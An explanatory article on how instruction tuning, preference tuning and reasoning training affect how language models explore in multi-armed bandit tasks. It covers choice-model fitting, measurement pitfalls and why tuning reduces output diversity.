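# How Instruction Tuning and Reasoning Training Change the Way Language Models Explore

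## What does it mean for a language model to explore?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. People now also run these models as agents, which take an action, see the result and act again. Such an agent repeatedly faces an old problem from decision theory. It can exploit, which means choosing whatever has worked best so far, or explore, which means trying something whose value it does not yet know. It needs to do both, because an agent that only exploits may settle permanently on a mediocre option, and one that only explores never uses what it has learned. How a model balances the two depends in part on its training. The later stages, which turn a text predictor into an assistant and then into a model that reasons before it answers, can shift this balance in unintended ways.

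The standard way to study the trade-off is the multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, which has K arms and T rounds. In each round, the player picks one arm and sees only what that arm pays. Each arm has a fixed average payoff that the player does not know. The original application was medical trials, in which a doctor treats one patient after another and has to give some of them the worse treatment to find out which works better.

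Take two machines. Machine A pays one point on 60% of pulls, machine B on 40%, and the player has 100 rounds. Someone who knew this would pull A every time. Regret is the reward lost by not doing so:

R(T) = μ\*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

Here μ\* is the best arm's average payoff and μ(a_t) is the average payoff of the arm the player chose in round t. Every pull of B adds 0.2 to regret. A player who flips a coin each round pulls B about fifty times and ends with a regret of about 10.

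The greedy rule tries each arm once, then always pulls the one with the best average so far. Suppose A's first pull yields nothing and B's yields a point, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. A's average is now zero, and B's will always stay above zero, so the greedy player pulls B for all the remaining rounds and ends with a regret of 19.8, nearly twice the coin-flipper's. More rounds would not help, because the player would have to pull A again to correct the mistake, and the rule prevents that.

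Epsilon-greedy is the simplest fix. It follows the greedy rule most of the time, but with a small probability ε it picks an arm at random. Its flaw, as Slivkins points out, is that these random picks ignore earlier results. An arm that did badly in fifty pulls is as likely to be picked at random as one that did badly in its only pull.

Two better algorithms use uncertainty. UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and picks the arm with the highest total. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of pulls, so an arm with four times as many pulls gets half the bonus. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true average reward, draws one value from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. An arm with few pulls has a wide distribution, so it is more likely to produce a high draw than an arm with many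 pulls.

Psychologists use the same algorithms to describe how people explore. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (Tomov, Truong and colleagues, 2020) uses restaurants to explain the difference between directed and random exploration. In directed exploration, a diner chooses a restaurant because little is known about it. They might pass over a favourite for a place that has just opened, and keep going back until it is clear the new one is no better. In random exploration, the diner picks restaurants more or less at random, as someone might after moving to a new neighbourhood. UCB is the usual model of directed exploration, and Thompson sampling is a usual model of random exploration. People seem to do both, since the choices of the 31 people in the paper's experiment fitted a mixture of the two algorithms better than either one alone.

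Exploring is also worth more when there is time left to use what it reveals. In Wang and Wilson's (2026) experiments, reported in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, people with six free choices picked the less familiar machine more often than people with only one. They also picked the machine with the worse record more often, which counts as random exploration. But "random" in this literature means any variability that the researcher's model of the choices doesn't explain. Wang and Wilson showed participants the same choice twice without telling them, and from how often people repeated their answer, estimated that at least 14% of the variability was a fixed response to what was on the screen. This caution matters even more for language models, because an experimenter can turn off random sampling and still see choices that look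 erratic.

### From probabilities to a choice

A language model does not output a choice directly. It outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a separate step picks one. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, describes the main ways of doing so. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. (Greedy decoding has nothing to do with the greedy bandit rule. If a model rates the untested machine as the most probable answer, greedy decoding will explore.)

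Temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. The sampler raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model is asked which machine to pull and gives "A" a probability of 0.8 and "B" 0.2. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, 0.5 raises A's probability to 0.94, and 2 lowers it to 0.67. Temperature 0 amounts to greedy decoding.

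A higher temperature produces a crude form of random exploration. The extra randomness does not depend on how often each arm has been tried, so it is closer to epsilon-greedy than to Thompson sampling. It also has little effect when the model is nearly certain. An option with a probability of 0.1% at temperature 1 has a probability of only about 3% at temperature 2.

Temperature has a further problem when an action is longer than one token. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) argues that temperature adds variety token by token, whereas an agent needs variety among whole actions. The paper's method generates several candidate actions, scores each one as a whole and samples among them. It substantially outperformed temperature sampling on bandit tasks. Temperature should have a similar problem when a model reasons in writing first, because the reasoning has mostly settled the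 choice of machine before the model reaches the token that names it. Some newer models have also dropped the temperature setting. Barolo notes that GPT-5 lets users adjust how much effort goes into thinking but not the temperature.

### What each stage of training rewards

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its score improves when it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next, so the best possible score comes from matching the frequencies in the text. If writers continue a phrase in five different ways, a good predictor spreads its probability over all five. The resulting base model continues text rather than following instructions, so it may respond to a question about which slot machine to pull with another question.

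Instruction tuning, which Barolo calls supervised fine-tuning, keeps the same scoring rule but trains the model to predict good responses to instructions. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, learned from roughly 13,000 examples written by people, while current models often use millions, many of them machine-generated.

Preference tuning scores a language model on how much people like its responses, rather than on how well it imitates examples. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several responses to the same prompt, and a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings. The language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, under a constraint that stops it from changing so much that it loses its command of language. A later method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model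 and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Neither method gives extra reward for spreading probability over many acceptable responses, and tuned models often show mode collapse, a concentration on a few typical responses.

In reasoning training, a model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer and earns a reward if a computer check shows the answer is correct. The problems are mostly in mathematics, coding and logic. In the recipe Barolo describes, the model trains on a small set of worked demonstrations before reinforcement learning. This training makes it useful to run the model in thinking mode, where it writes out its reasoning before it commits to a choice. Many models let the user turn thinking on and off or set a budget for it.

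None of these stages, in its standard form, rewards a model for playing a bandit well, so any skill it has must be a by-product. That skill might come from textbooks on bandit algorithms in the training text, or from problem-solving habits that carry over from mathematics. Human raters' preference for confident-sounding answers might equally weaken it.

### Three things called exploration

Researchers use "explore" to mean at least three different things, and people often read a result about one as a result about another.

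One meaning of exploration is answer variety, which can be measured by asking a model the same question many times and counting the different answers, or different routes to an answer. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) uses the word in roughly this sense. It treats base models as high-diversity and aligned models (those tuned to follow instructions and preferences) as low-diversity, and examines how each should use a fixed number of attempts. An aligned model has usually covered its few approaches already and gains more from refining them. A base model still has viable approaches it hasn't sampled, and refining a few early answers uses up attempts that would have found them.

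In the bandit sense, exploration concerns choices made across rounds. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, define it as deliberately gathering information to evaluate alternatives and reduce uncertainty. The question is whether the model's next choice depends sensibly on the history of earlier rounds.

Another kind of exploration is training search, which happens during reasoning training. The algorithm samples many attempts at a problem and reinforces those that succeed, so it can only reinforce what it happens to sample. According to a survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), this exploration comes mainly from randomness in token sampling, which developers adjust through temperature and a term that rewards entropy (a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is). Exploration gets harder as solutions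 get longer because, according to the survey, the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning chain. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, a twenty-step solution is entirely correct about 12% of the time and a fifty-step solution about 0.5% of the time.

In training search, the training procedure explores, but the model it produces does not have to. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) separates historical exploration, which favours answers that have rarely come up so far in training, from batch exploration, which favours different answers within one batch of attempts. In principle, historical exploration could try many different answers during training and still produce a model that gives nearly the same answer every time. This did not happen in the paper's experiments, where the two kinds of exploration tended to support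 each other.

A model can explore well across rounds with no answer variety, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues found with GPT-4. They had it press one of five buttons in each of 100 rounds, where the best button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. They ran it at temperature 0, where the same prompt brings the same reply. The prompt that worked hinted that exploring was worthwhile, listed the number of presses and the average reward for each button, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. A suffix failure is a run in which the model never presses the best button in the second half. With this prompt, GPT-4 had no suffix failures in ten runs, and a rate of 3% in forty longer runs of 200 rounds each.

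With a plain prompt at temperature 1, where replies can vary, four of ten runs ended in suffix failure, compared with five of ten at temperature 0. With a difference of only one run, the added randomness helped little or not at all. For comparison, the greedy rule fails 48% of the time on this task. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for a probability for each button and drew the choice from those probabilities. This added plenty of randomness, and there were no suffix failures, but the presses stayed spread over all five buttons to the end and the model never settled on the good one.

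Temperature 0 makes a clean test because it removes answer variety from any model, so any exploration that remains has to come from how the model responds to its history. The 2023 version of GPT-4 is long out of date as a guide to what models can do, but the separation between answer variety and exploration does not depend on its skill.

### Three comparisons that get mixed up

Evidence on how models explore comes from three kinds of comparison. Training-stage comparisons use two versions of a model, one trained further than the other, so their weights (the numbers the network has learned) differ. Thinking-mode comparisons use the same weights with written reasoning turned on or off. Temperature comparisons keep the weights and prompt the same and change only how randomly the model picks each token.

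The results in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allow some comparisons that isolate the effect of thinking and others that do not. A reader could compare GPT-4o-mini with o3-mini, but those models differ in both training and thinking, and probably in much else that OpenAI has not disclosed. Giving Gemini-2.5-flash a thinking budget of zero and then a larger one changes only the thinking. Thinking can't be turned off in DeepSeek-R1, so the researchers left it out of that part of the analysis. They also varied the temperature of their non-thinking models and found no significant shift in the parameters they fitted to the choices, so the effects they report for thinking are unlikely to come from randomness in the output. But Gemini-2.5-flash has still been trained to reason even when its thinking budget is zero, so its choices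 at that setting don't show how it would have chosen without that training.

The word "base" adds to the confusion because papers use it in different ways. Zhang and colleagues apply it to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash and DeepSeek-V3, which are chat models that have had instruction and preference tuning. These models are "base" only in the sense that they do not think before answering unless the prompt asks them to. Papers on reinforcement learning often use the word for whatever model the training started from, tuned or not. Even Barolo, who defines a base model strictly as one trained only on text prediction, describes ChatGPT in a footnote as an app around "a base GPT model (like GPT-5)". Readers who take the label literally can wrongly attribute the habits of a heavily tuned assistant to text prediction.

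## How is an exploration strategy measured?

A bandit experiment records the player's choice of arm and the reward in each round. Suppose a player wins 6 points from arm A, then 5 more, and switches to arm B. The player may be curious about B, inconsistent, or in the habit of alternating arms. One choice isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but hundreds often are. A curious player switches mostly to arms they have rarely tried, while an inconsistent one switches mostly when the arms look about equally good.

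Zhang and colleagues use this idea to compare language models with people. They work out what the player could have known before each choice and use that to calculate the probability of choosing each arm. They then find the parameter values that best fit the recorded choices.

Zhang and colleagues borrow two tasks from psychology. Samuel Gershman introduced the simpler one in 2018. It has two arms whose average payoffs stay fixed for ten rounds, then a new pair replaces them. The averages come from a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10, so many arms lose points on average. The harder task comes from *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans* (Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2006). It has four arms whose average payoffs drift from round to round. The best arm early on may be mediocre a hundred rounds later, so the player has to keep checking the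 others. They had records from 45 people on the two-armed task and 31 on the four-armed one, which ran for 300 rounds. Each language model, under each prompt or thinking setting, played 300 of the short games and 15 of the long ones.

### What the player could have known

To track a player's knowledge, Zhang and colleagues use a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity from noisy measurements. It keeps two numbers for each arm: Q, the estimated average payoff, and S, the uncertainty of that estimate (its standard deviation). When the player pulls an arm and gets a reward r, the numbers for that arm change as follows:

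κ = S² / (S² + σ²)

new Q = Q + κ(r − Q)

new S² = (1 − κ)S²

Here σ² is the variance of single payoffs around the arm's average. The gain, κ, sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest payoff. It is close to 1 for an arm the player knows nothing about and shrinks as the player observes more payoffs from that arm.

In the two-armed task, every arm starts with Q = 0 and S = 10, and σ² is 10. If the first pull gives a reward of 11, the gain is 0.91, so Q rises to 10 and S drops to about 3. If a second pull of the same arm gives a reward of 4, the gain is 0.48, so Q falls to 7.1 and S to 2.2. The other arm still has Q = 0 and S = 10.

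The drifting task needs a further update between rounds, which applies to every arm whether or not the player pulled it:

Q ← λQ + (1 − λ)θ

S² ← λ²S² + σ_d²

With λ = 0.9836 and θ = 50, the estimate for a neglected arm moves back towards 50, and its uncertainty grows because of σ_d², the variance of the random drift. If a player pulls an arm every round and then ignores it for a hundred rounds, S for that arm roughly quadruples with these settings.

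In this step, Zhang and colleagues set the constants to the task's true values instead of estimating them, then calculate Q and S directly from the record. This assumes that every player learns like an ideal statistician who already knows how the task works. If a language model averages numbers badly, its real beliefs will differ from Q, and the difference will probably look like randomness in its choices.

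### From beliefs to choices

The choice rule gives each arm a probability proportional to

exp(β[Q + φS + ρ·repeat])

where "repeat" is 1 for the arm chosen in the previous round and 0 for the others. The square brackets hold the arm's overall appeal, measured in points. The uncertainty bonus φ converts uncertainty into points, so with φ = 1 an extra point of uncertainty is worth as much as an extra point of average payoff. Perseveration, ρ, is the number of points that repetition adds to an arm's appeal. The inverse temperature β sets how closely choices follow appeal. At β = 0 all arms are equally likely, and at a very high β the player nearly always takes the most appealing one.

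Suppose arm A has a mean of 5 and an uncertainty of 1, while arm B has a mean of 4 and an uncertainty of 3. If we ignore ρ and set φ = 1, A's appeal is 6 and B's is 7, and with β = 0.4 the player picks A about 40% of the time. With φ = 0, only the means count, and the player picks A about 60% of the time. Raising β to 2 while keeping φ at 0 increases that to about 88%.

With β = 2 and φ = 1, however, A's share drops to 12%. A player with a high β chooses consistently, so if φ is also positive, the player explores reliably. A low β indicates only random exploration.

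Leaving out ρ can distort φ badly. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the four-armed human data without ρ, φ was 0.16, which is hardly distinguishable from zero. When they included ρ, φ was 0.88 and ρ was 5.45 points. This is probably because the arm a person keeps repeating is also the arm they know best. Without ρ, the fit can only treat the repetition as a dislike of uncertainty, which cancels out much of the person's real attraction to uncertainty.

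This may explain an odd result in Daw and colleagues' original four-armed experiment. Eleven of the 14 participants said in interviews that they sometimes tried different machines to work out which was currently best, yet the fitted uncertainty bonus was negligible. None of the three choice rules the researchers describe had a term for repetition.

### Fitting the parameters

Once β, φ and ρ have values, the rule gives a probability for every choice in the record. In the example, the probability that the player picks B is 60% with β = 0.4 and φ = 1, and 12% with β = 2 and φ = 0. If the player did pick B, that choice was five times as likely under the first pair of values as under the second. The values that best fit a whole record are those that give the highest product when the probabilities of all its choices are multiplied together.

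Zhang and colleagues use a hierarchical Bayesian model because a ten-round game is too short to estimate three parameters reliably for one player, and treating all players as identical would hide real differences. Each player has their own β, φ and ρ, drawn from a normal distribution shared by the group, such as all the people or all the runs of one language model under one prompt. Estimates for a player with little data are therefore pulled toward the group average. The researchers start by treating a wide range of group averages as almost equally plausible, then use a program called Stan to draw many sets of parameter values in proportion to how plausible they are given the data. The main figure they report is the group average, with a standard deviation to show its uncertainty.

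Researchers check a rule by using it to predict the choices of players left out of the fitting. For people on the two-armed task, a rule with β alone gave the choices they made a typical probability of about 67%, compared with 50% for coin-flipping. Adding φ and ρ raised this to about 72%. For the language models, no single rule predicted best in every case.

### Randomness that fades with learning

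The rule above has one β for the whole game, but a sensible player becomes less random as they learn. Thompson sampling does this automatically, since its random draws vary less as its beliefs sharpen. Gershman's alternative for two arms, a probit model, allows for it:

P(arm 1) = F(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

F is the cumulative normal distribution, which maps 0 to a probability of 50% and 1 to 84%. V is the difference between the two estimated means, and RU (relative uncertainty) is the difference between the two uncertainties. TU (total uncertainty) is the square root of the sum of the two squared uncertainties. The weight w₂ measures directed exploration, much as φ does, and w₃ measures randomness that increases with total uncertainty.

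Zhang and colleagues estimated the three weights for people at roughly 0.03, 0.14 and 0.88. For arms A and B from the earlier example, these weights give a probability of about 51% of choosing A. If both uncertainties halve and the means stay the same, that probability rises to 67%, because there is less to learn from B and a one-point lead is better evidence that A's average reward is higher.

Experiments can separate the two kinds of exploration. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras (2018), in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, told 116 people which machines were "safe" (the same payoff every time) and which were "risky" (varying payoffs). Pairing a risky machine with a safe one changed how big an advantage the safe machine needed before people chose it as often as the risky one, but had no significant effect on how sharply choices responded to a difference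 in value. When both machines were the same type, choices responded to value differences with different sharpness for risky pairs than for safe pairs, but the advantage one machine needed to be chosen as often as the other did not differ significantly. A model with both kinds of exploration also fitted the choices better than a model with only one.

Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras use "random exploration" only for variability in choices that grows with total uncertainty, and attribute the rest to inverse temperature (β). Zhang and colleagues count any low β as random exploration. A language model whose choices are equally erratic in round 1 and round 300 would be exploring randomly under Zhang and colleagues' definition, but only noisy under the narrower one.

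Zhang and colleagues also fit a model that measures this fading directly. An arm's score is its average payoff plus random noise, and the noise shrinks as the player pulls the arm:

score = average payoff + noise / (pulls + 1)^α

With α = 0, the noise never shrinks. With α = 0.5, it falls to half its initial level after three pulls and to a quarter after fifteen. In theory, an α of 0.5 gives the best trade-off over a long game. A player with a lower α explores too much, and one with a higher α stops exploring too early.

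### Changing what information is worth

A positive φ shows that a player tends to choose uncertain arms, but not why. Some people like to gamble. *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses* points out that a taste for uncertainty should stay the same however many choices remain, whereas the value of information depends on how many are left.

The horizon task, which Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014, relies on this difference. Each game has two machines. The first four choices are forced, and the player then gets either one free choice or six, as in Wang and Wilson's experiments. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* describes unequal games, in which the player sees one payoff from one machine and three from the other, and equal games, in which the player sees two from each. Directed exploration is how much more often the player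 chooses the less familiar machine in long unequal games than in short ones. Random exploration is how much more often the player chooses the machine with the lower average payoff in long equal games than in short ones.

In short games, the player has only one choice left, so nothing they learn from it can help them. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* therefore uses these games as a baseline for each person's general attitude to ambiguity and their usual inconsistency. Someone who picks the unfamiliar machine 60% of the time in both short and long games likes uncertainty, but their directed-exploration score is zero. If they picked it 40% of the time in short games and 60% in long ones, their score would be 20 points.

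Forced choices also help separate value from uncertainty. In ordinary bandit games, players pull good arms more often, so the arm with the best record is usually also the one they know most about. *Increased Baseline Pupil Size Linked to Uncertainty Avoidance in Decision Making* therefore analyses only the first free choice in each game, before the player's own decisions can link the two again.

Zhang and colleagues' two tasks don't vary the horizon in this way. Their φ therefore measures attraction to uncertain arms, which may or may not be information-seeking. It also stays constant within a game, although information is worthless in the last round. (Tasks in which looking at evidence earns nothing need another kind of model, one that describes when the player stops looking.)

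### Measures that need no fitted model

Some measures can be calculated directly from the record of the player's choices. One is action coverage, the share of available arms the player has tried at least once. Low coverage is a clear sign of poor exploration, but full coverage is little evidence of a good strategy, because even the greedy rule tries every arm once before it settles on one.

Greedy frequency is the share of rounds in which the player picks the arm with the best average so far. It distinguishes poorly between strategies. On the two-armed task, Zhang and colleagues found rates of 89% for people, 88% for Thompson sampling, and 91% for both UCB and epsilon-greedy, although these strategies explore in quite different ways.

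Suffix failures (here, runs that never return to the best arm in the second half) show the damage that poor exploration does. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also record how often the player chooses the least-used arm, scaled so that 1 means perfectly even use of all arms. A score that stays high late in the game indicates a player who never settles. Their results for the task with five buttons and 100 rounds show how these measures can disagree:

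| Player | Reward (0 = always a worse button, 1 = always the best) | Greedy frequency | Suffix failures | Use of least-chosen button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 0.40 | 100% | 48% | 0.05 |
| UCB | 0.55 | 76% | 2% | 0.18 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 62% | 1% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 0.63 | 52% | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt, asked for probabilities | 0.33 | 45% | 0% | 0.41 |

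GPT-4 with the plain prompt earned a higher median reward than every algorithm in the table, but in half its runs it had abandoned the best button by the halfway point. Each GPT-4 median comes from only ten runs, compared with 1,000 for each algorithm, and the runs with the plain prompt tended to go either very well or very badly. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended this condition to 500 rounds, more than 60% of runs failed and GPT-4's average reward fell clearly behind. In the shorter runs, GPT-4 was also less greedy than Thompson sampling, so choosing the best-looking button less often does not guarantee useful exploration.

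Regret measures how much reward a player loses in total, but it doesn't show whether the player never found the good option or found it and didn't use it. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, separate these two losses in games where a language model searches rooms and mazes for valuable balls. After each episode, they calculate the best score a perfect player could get using only what the model has discovered. The gap between the best possible score and this one is the loss from poor exploration, and the gap between this one and the model's actual score is the loss from not exploiting what it found.

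In an example from the paper, an agent's regret is 6, all of it due to things the agent hasn't discovered. After the agent spends an episode looking around, its regret doubles to 12, but only 3 of those points come from missing knowledge. The exploration has therefore worked, although total regret alone would suggest it had failed. The method requires calculating the perfect player's score, which is often impractical outside small, artificial worlds. Grams and colleagues also track the share of places the agent has visited, which is the equivalent of action coverage when exploring means going somewhere new.

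### How far the fitted parameters can be trusted

A basic test of any fitting method is whether it can recover known parameters from simulated data. Zhang and colleagues drew parameters from the range they had estimated for people and simulated 100 players who followed the choice rule exactly for 300 rounds of the four-armed task. The true group averages were 0.168 for β, 0.879 for φ and 5.45 for ρ, and the fit returned 0.171, 0.872 and 5.41.

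So the method works well for players who follow the rule and resemble people, but language models may not do either. On this same task, their fitted φ ranged from about −10.5 to −2.5, far from the values used in the simulation.

A harder test is to fit the rule to players known to behave differently, as Zhang and colleagues did with standard bandit algorithms. In the ten-round, two-armed task, UCB got a φ of 1.4, which is reasonable for an algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty. But Thompson sampling got −1.8 and epsilon-greedy got −5.6, although neither has a rule for avoiding uncertain arms. Both mostly choose arms they already know well, and φ seems to partly reflect this.

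In the drifting four-armed task, UCB itself had a fitted φ of about −10. Taken at face value, this would mean that UCB, the textbook example of directed exploration, strongly avoids uncertainty. UCB's fitted φ was large and positive only with two arms, although Zhang and colleagues describe it that way in their general discussion.

The probable cause is that UCB and the Kalman filter measure uncertainty differently. Zhang and colleagues' version of UCB assumes that payoffs never change. If it doesn't choose an arm from round 100 to round 200, the arm's bonus grows by only about 6%. Meanwhile, the Kalman filter's uncertainty about the arm can quadruple, because the payoff may have drifted. UCB then keeps passing over arms that the filter rates as highly uncertain, which produces a negative φ in the fit. A language model that fails to allow for drift could get a negative φ for the same reason,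 even if it isn't averse to uncertainty.

### When β is close to zero

φ can also be misleading when choices barely depend on payoffs. Zhang and colleagues ran epsilon-greedy on the two-armed task for 300 rounds and varied how often it chose at random. φ rose with randomness, from about −4.5 at 10% random choice to about 27 at 90%, where β was only 0.012. A φ of 27 would suggest a very strong preference for uncertain arms, but epsilon-greedy ignores uncertainty.

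The reason becomes clear when β is multiplied through the brackets:

β[Q + φS] = βQ + (βφ)S

The choices show how strongly the player responds to payoff, which is β, and to uncertainty, which is βφ. The only way to estimate φ is to divide the second by the first. If the response to uncertainty is 0.1, φ is 0.25 when β is 0.4 and 10 when β is 0.01. As β approaches zero, even a small chance correlation between the choices and uncertainty can produce a huge φ, positive or negative.

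In the 90% random case, βφ is about 0.32. By the end of 300 rounds, each arm has been pulled well over a hundred times, and their uncertainties differ by only about 0.03 points. At this βφ, that difference changes the probability of choosing an arm by roughly 0.2 percentage points. The small pattern behind the estimate may come from the start of the game, because the algorithm always pulls each arm once before its normal rule begins, so in the second round it always picks the arm it has not yet pulled.

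The estimate of 27 looks precise despite this problem, because its reported standard deviation is about 2. A better safeguard is to check βφ as well, or to calculate how much the uncertainty term changes the choice probabilities. For UCB on the four-armed task, βφ is about −0.57, compared with 0.15 for people. A small β alone therefore doesn't explain UCB's negative value, which again suggests the mismatch over drift as a cause.

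### Temperature, labels and position

Sampling temperature can change β without changing the language model's preferences. If a model's probabilities for the arms follow the choice rule exactly, sampling at temperature 2 rather than 1 halves the fitted β and leaves φ and ρ unchanged. Two models with identical preferences could therefore appear to differ in random exploration because their developers chose different default temperatures. This probably doesn't explain Zhang and colleagues' results, given their temperature check, but it could matter for models whose probabilities are spread more evenly across the arms.

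A low β also doesn't prove that a model chose randomly. At temperature 0, a model might cycle through four buttons in order. Its choices would be perfectly predictable, but the fitted β would be close to zero because those choices don't depend on payoffs. In the drifting task, φ could also be positive, because the next button in the sequence is always the one the model has gone longest without choosing.

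A language model's preference for certain labels or positions can also distort these measurements. Zhang and colleagues' prompts number the machines, and a model might favour "2" or whichever machine is listed last. Neither their main choice rule nor the probit model has a term for such a preference, so it would affect the other parameters instead. Choosing the favoured machine looks like random exploration when that machine is the worse one, and like directed exploration when the model has rarely tried it. After many pulls, the same preference looks like perseveration or a dislike of uncertainty.

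Experiments with people guard against side preferences in two ways. The pupil-size study randomly assigned the machines' colours and positions in each trial, so that a preference for the left would not favour any particular kind of machine. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* includes a constant in its choice model for each person's overall preference for left or right. Both methods would be easy to use with a language model, by shuffling the labels between games and adding one constant per label to the choice rule.

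## Why does preference tuning make outputs less varied?

Tuning tends to worsen arbitrary biases in language models, such as favouring the machine labelled "2" for no good reason. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked several versions of Meta's Llama-3.1 for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each. The base model used the whole range, with a mild lean towards 7. Llama-Instruct, Meta's tuned version, answered 7 most of the time. People also say 7 too often when they try to be random, so the lean probably came from human text and was then magnified by tuning. Measured by chi-squared, the tuned versions were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread than the base model.

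In some games, being predictable means losing. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could see the probability of each move and always played the one that beats the model's most likely move. In hide and seek, the program searched the most likely of seven hiding places. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for the 70-billion-parameter versions. Tulu is a separate, open recipe for tuning Llama, with a model available from each stage.

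| Version of Llama-3.1 | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu after instruction tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu after preference tuning | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu after reinforcement learning on checkable answers | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Even the base model is more predictable than a random player. The program found it in about 25% of rounds, compared with 14% for a player who hides at random and 69% for Llama-Instruct. In the Tulu versions, most of the loss of randomness comes from the first two stages, instruction tuning and preference tuning. Instruction tuning has the larger effect in hide and seek, while preference tuning has the larger effect in rock-paper-scissors.

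### What the training objective favours

The constraint that keeps a preference-tuned model close to its starting point is usually a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability for response y, p(y) the tuned model's probability and r(y) the reward. Tuning tries to maximise

score = Σ p(y) · [r(y) − τ ln(p(y)/p₀(y))]

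where the sum runs over all possible responses. The KL strength τ is the price of moving away from the starting model. (Many papers call it β.)

At the best possible p, moving a sliver of probability from one response to another cannot raise the score. That requires the quantity in square brackets to be the same for every response, which gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/τ)

Direct preference optimisation aims at the same optimum.

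When the penalty is weak, a small difference in reward can make one response nearly certain. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and one earns 0.2 more reward. With τ = 1, the better response ends up with 55% of the probability. With τ = 0.1 it gets 88%, and with τ = 0.05 it gets 98%.

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential factor cancels and the responses keep their original proportions. A model that starts with a hundred equally good jokes about coffee should therefore still produce all hundred after tuning. The formula explains why tuning removes bad jokes, as intended, but not why it reduces variety among the good ones.

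Yet tuned models do repeat themselves when many different answers would be acceptable. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who fitted the bandit parameters) gives an example in which a model continues a story that starts with the words "Without a goodbye". All three sample stories begin with a woman called Elara vanishing and her side of the bed being cold.

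### A preference for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues blame the people who rate the responses. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, and tend to judge it truer and better. If raters have this bias, the reward contains two parts:

r(y) = u(y) + α ln p₀(y)

Here u(y) is the response's real quality. The second part is larger for text that the starting model finds more probable, and α sets how much this typicality counts. (This α has nothing to do with the noise exponent in the previous section.) Substituting the new reward into the optimum gives

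p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/τ) · exp(u(y)/τ)

Among equally good responses, the last factor cancels again, but the starting probabilities are now raised to a power greater than 1. Suppose three equally good jokes start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice τ, so the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which become about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05 when rescaled to sum to one. Entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.64 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Rarer answers lose proportionally more probability, so a joke that started fifty times less likely than the favourite would become 125,000 times less likely.

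This is the same as sampling at a temperature of one third, except that it acts on whole responses rather than individual tokens. A weaker penalty (smaller τ) reduces variety further because it increases α/τ.

To check that the bias exists, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the response that was more probable under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

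The fit supports the direction of the bias much better than its size. The estimate of α uses probability per token, while the derivation uses the probability of the whole response, and a rating on HelpSteer's scale isn't the same unit as a reward model's output. The exponent of 12.4 that comes from α = 0.57 and τ = 0.05 is therefore not a reliable estimate. It would give the favourite of the three jokes 99.8% of the probability. Some of the apparent bias may not be bias at all, since two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable.

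Errors in the reward model, like typicality, can break ties between responses. The noise in Zhang, Yu and colleagues' model depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when responses to the same prompt compete. A real reward model also makes errors that differ from one response to the next. With a small τ, those errors would strongly favour some responses, though not necessarily typical ones. More data might reduce such errors, but it wouldn't remove a bias that raters share. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about typicality bias, which persists however large the preference dataset gets.

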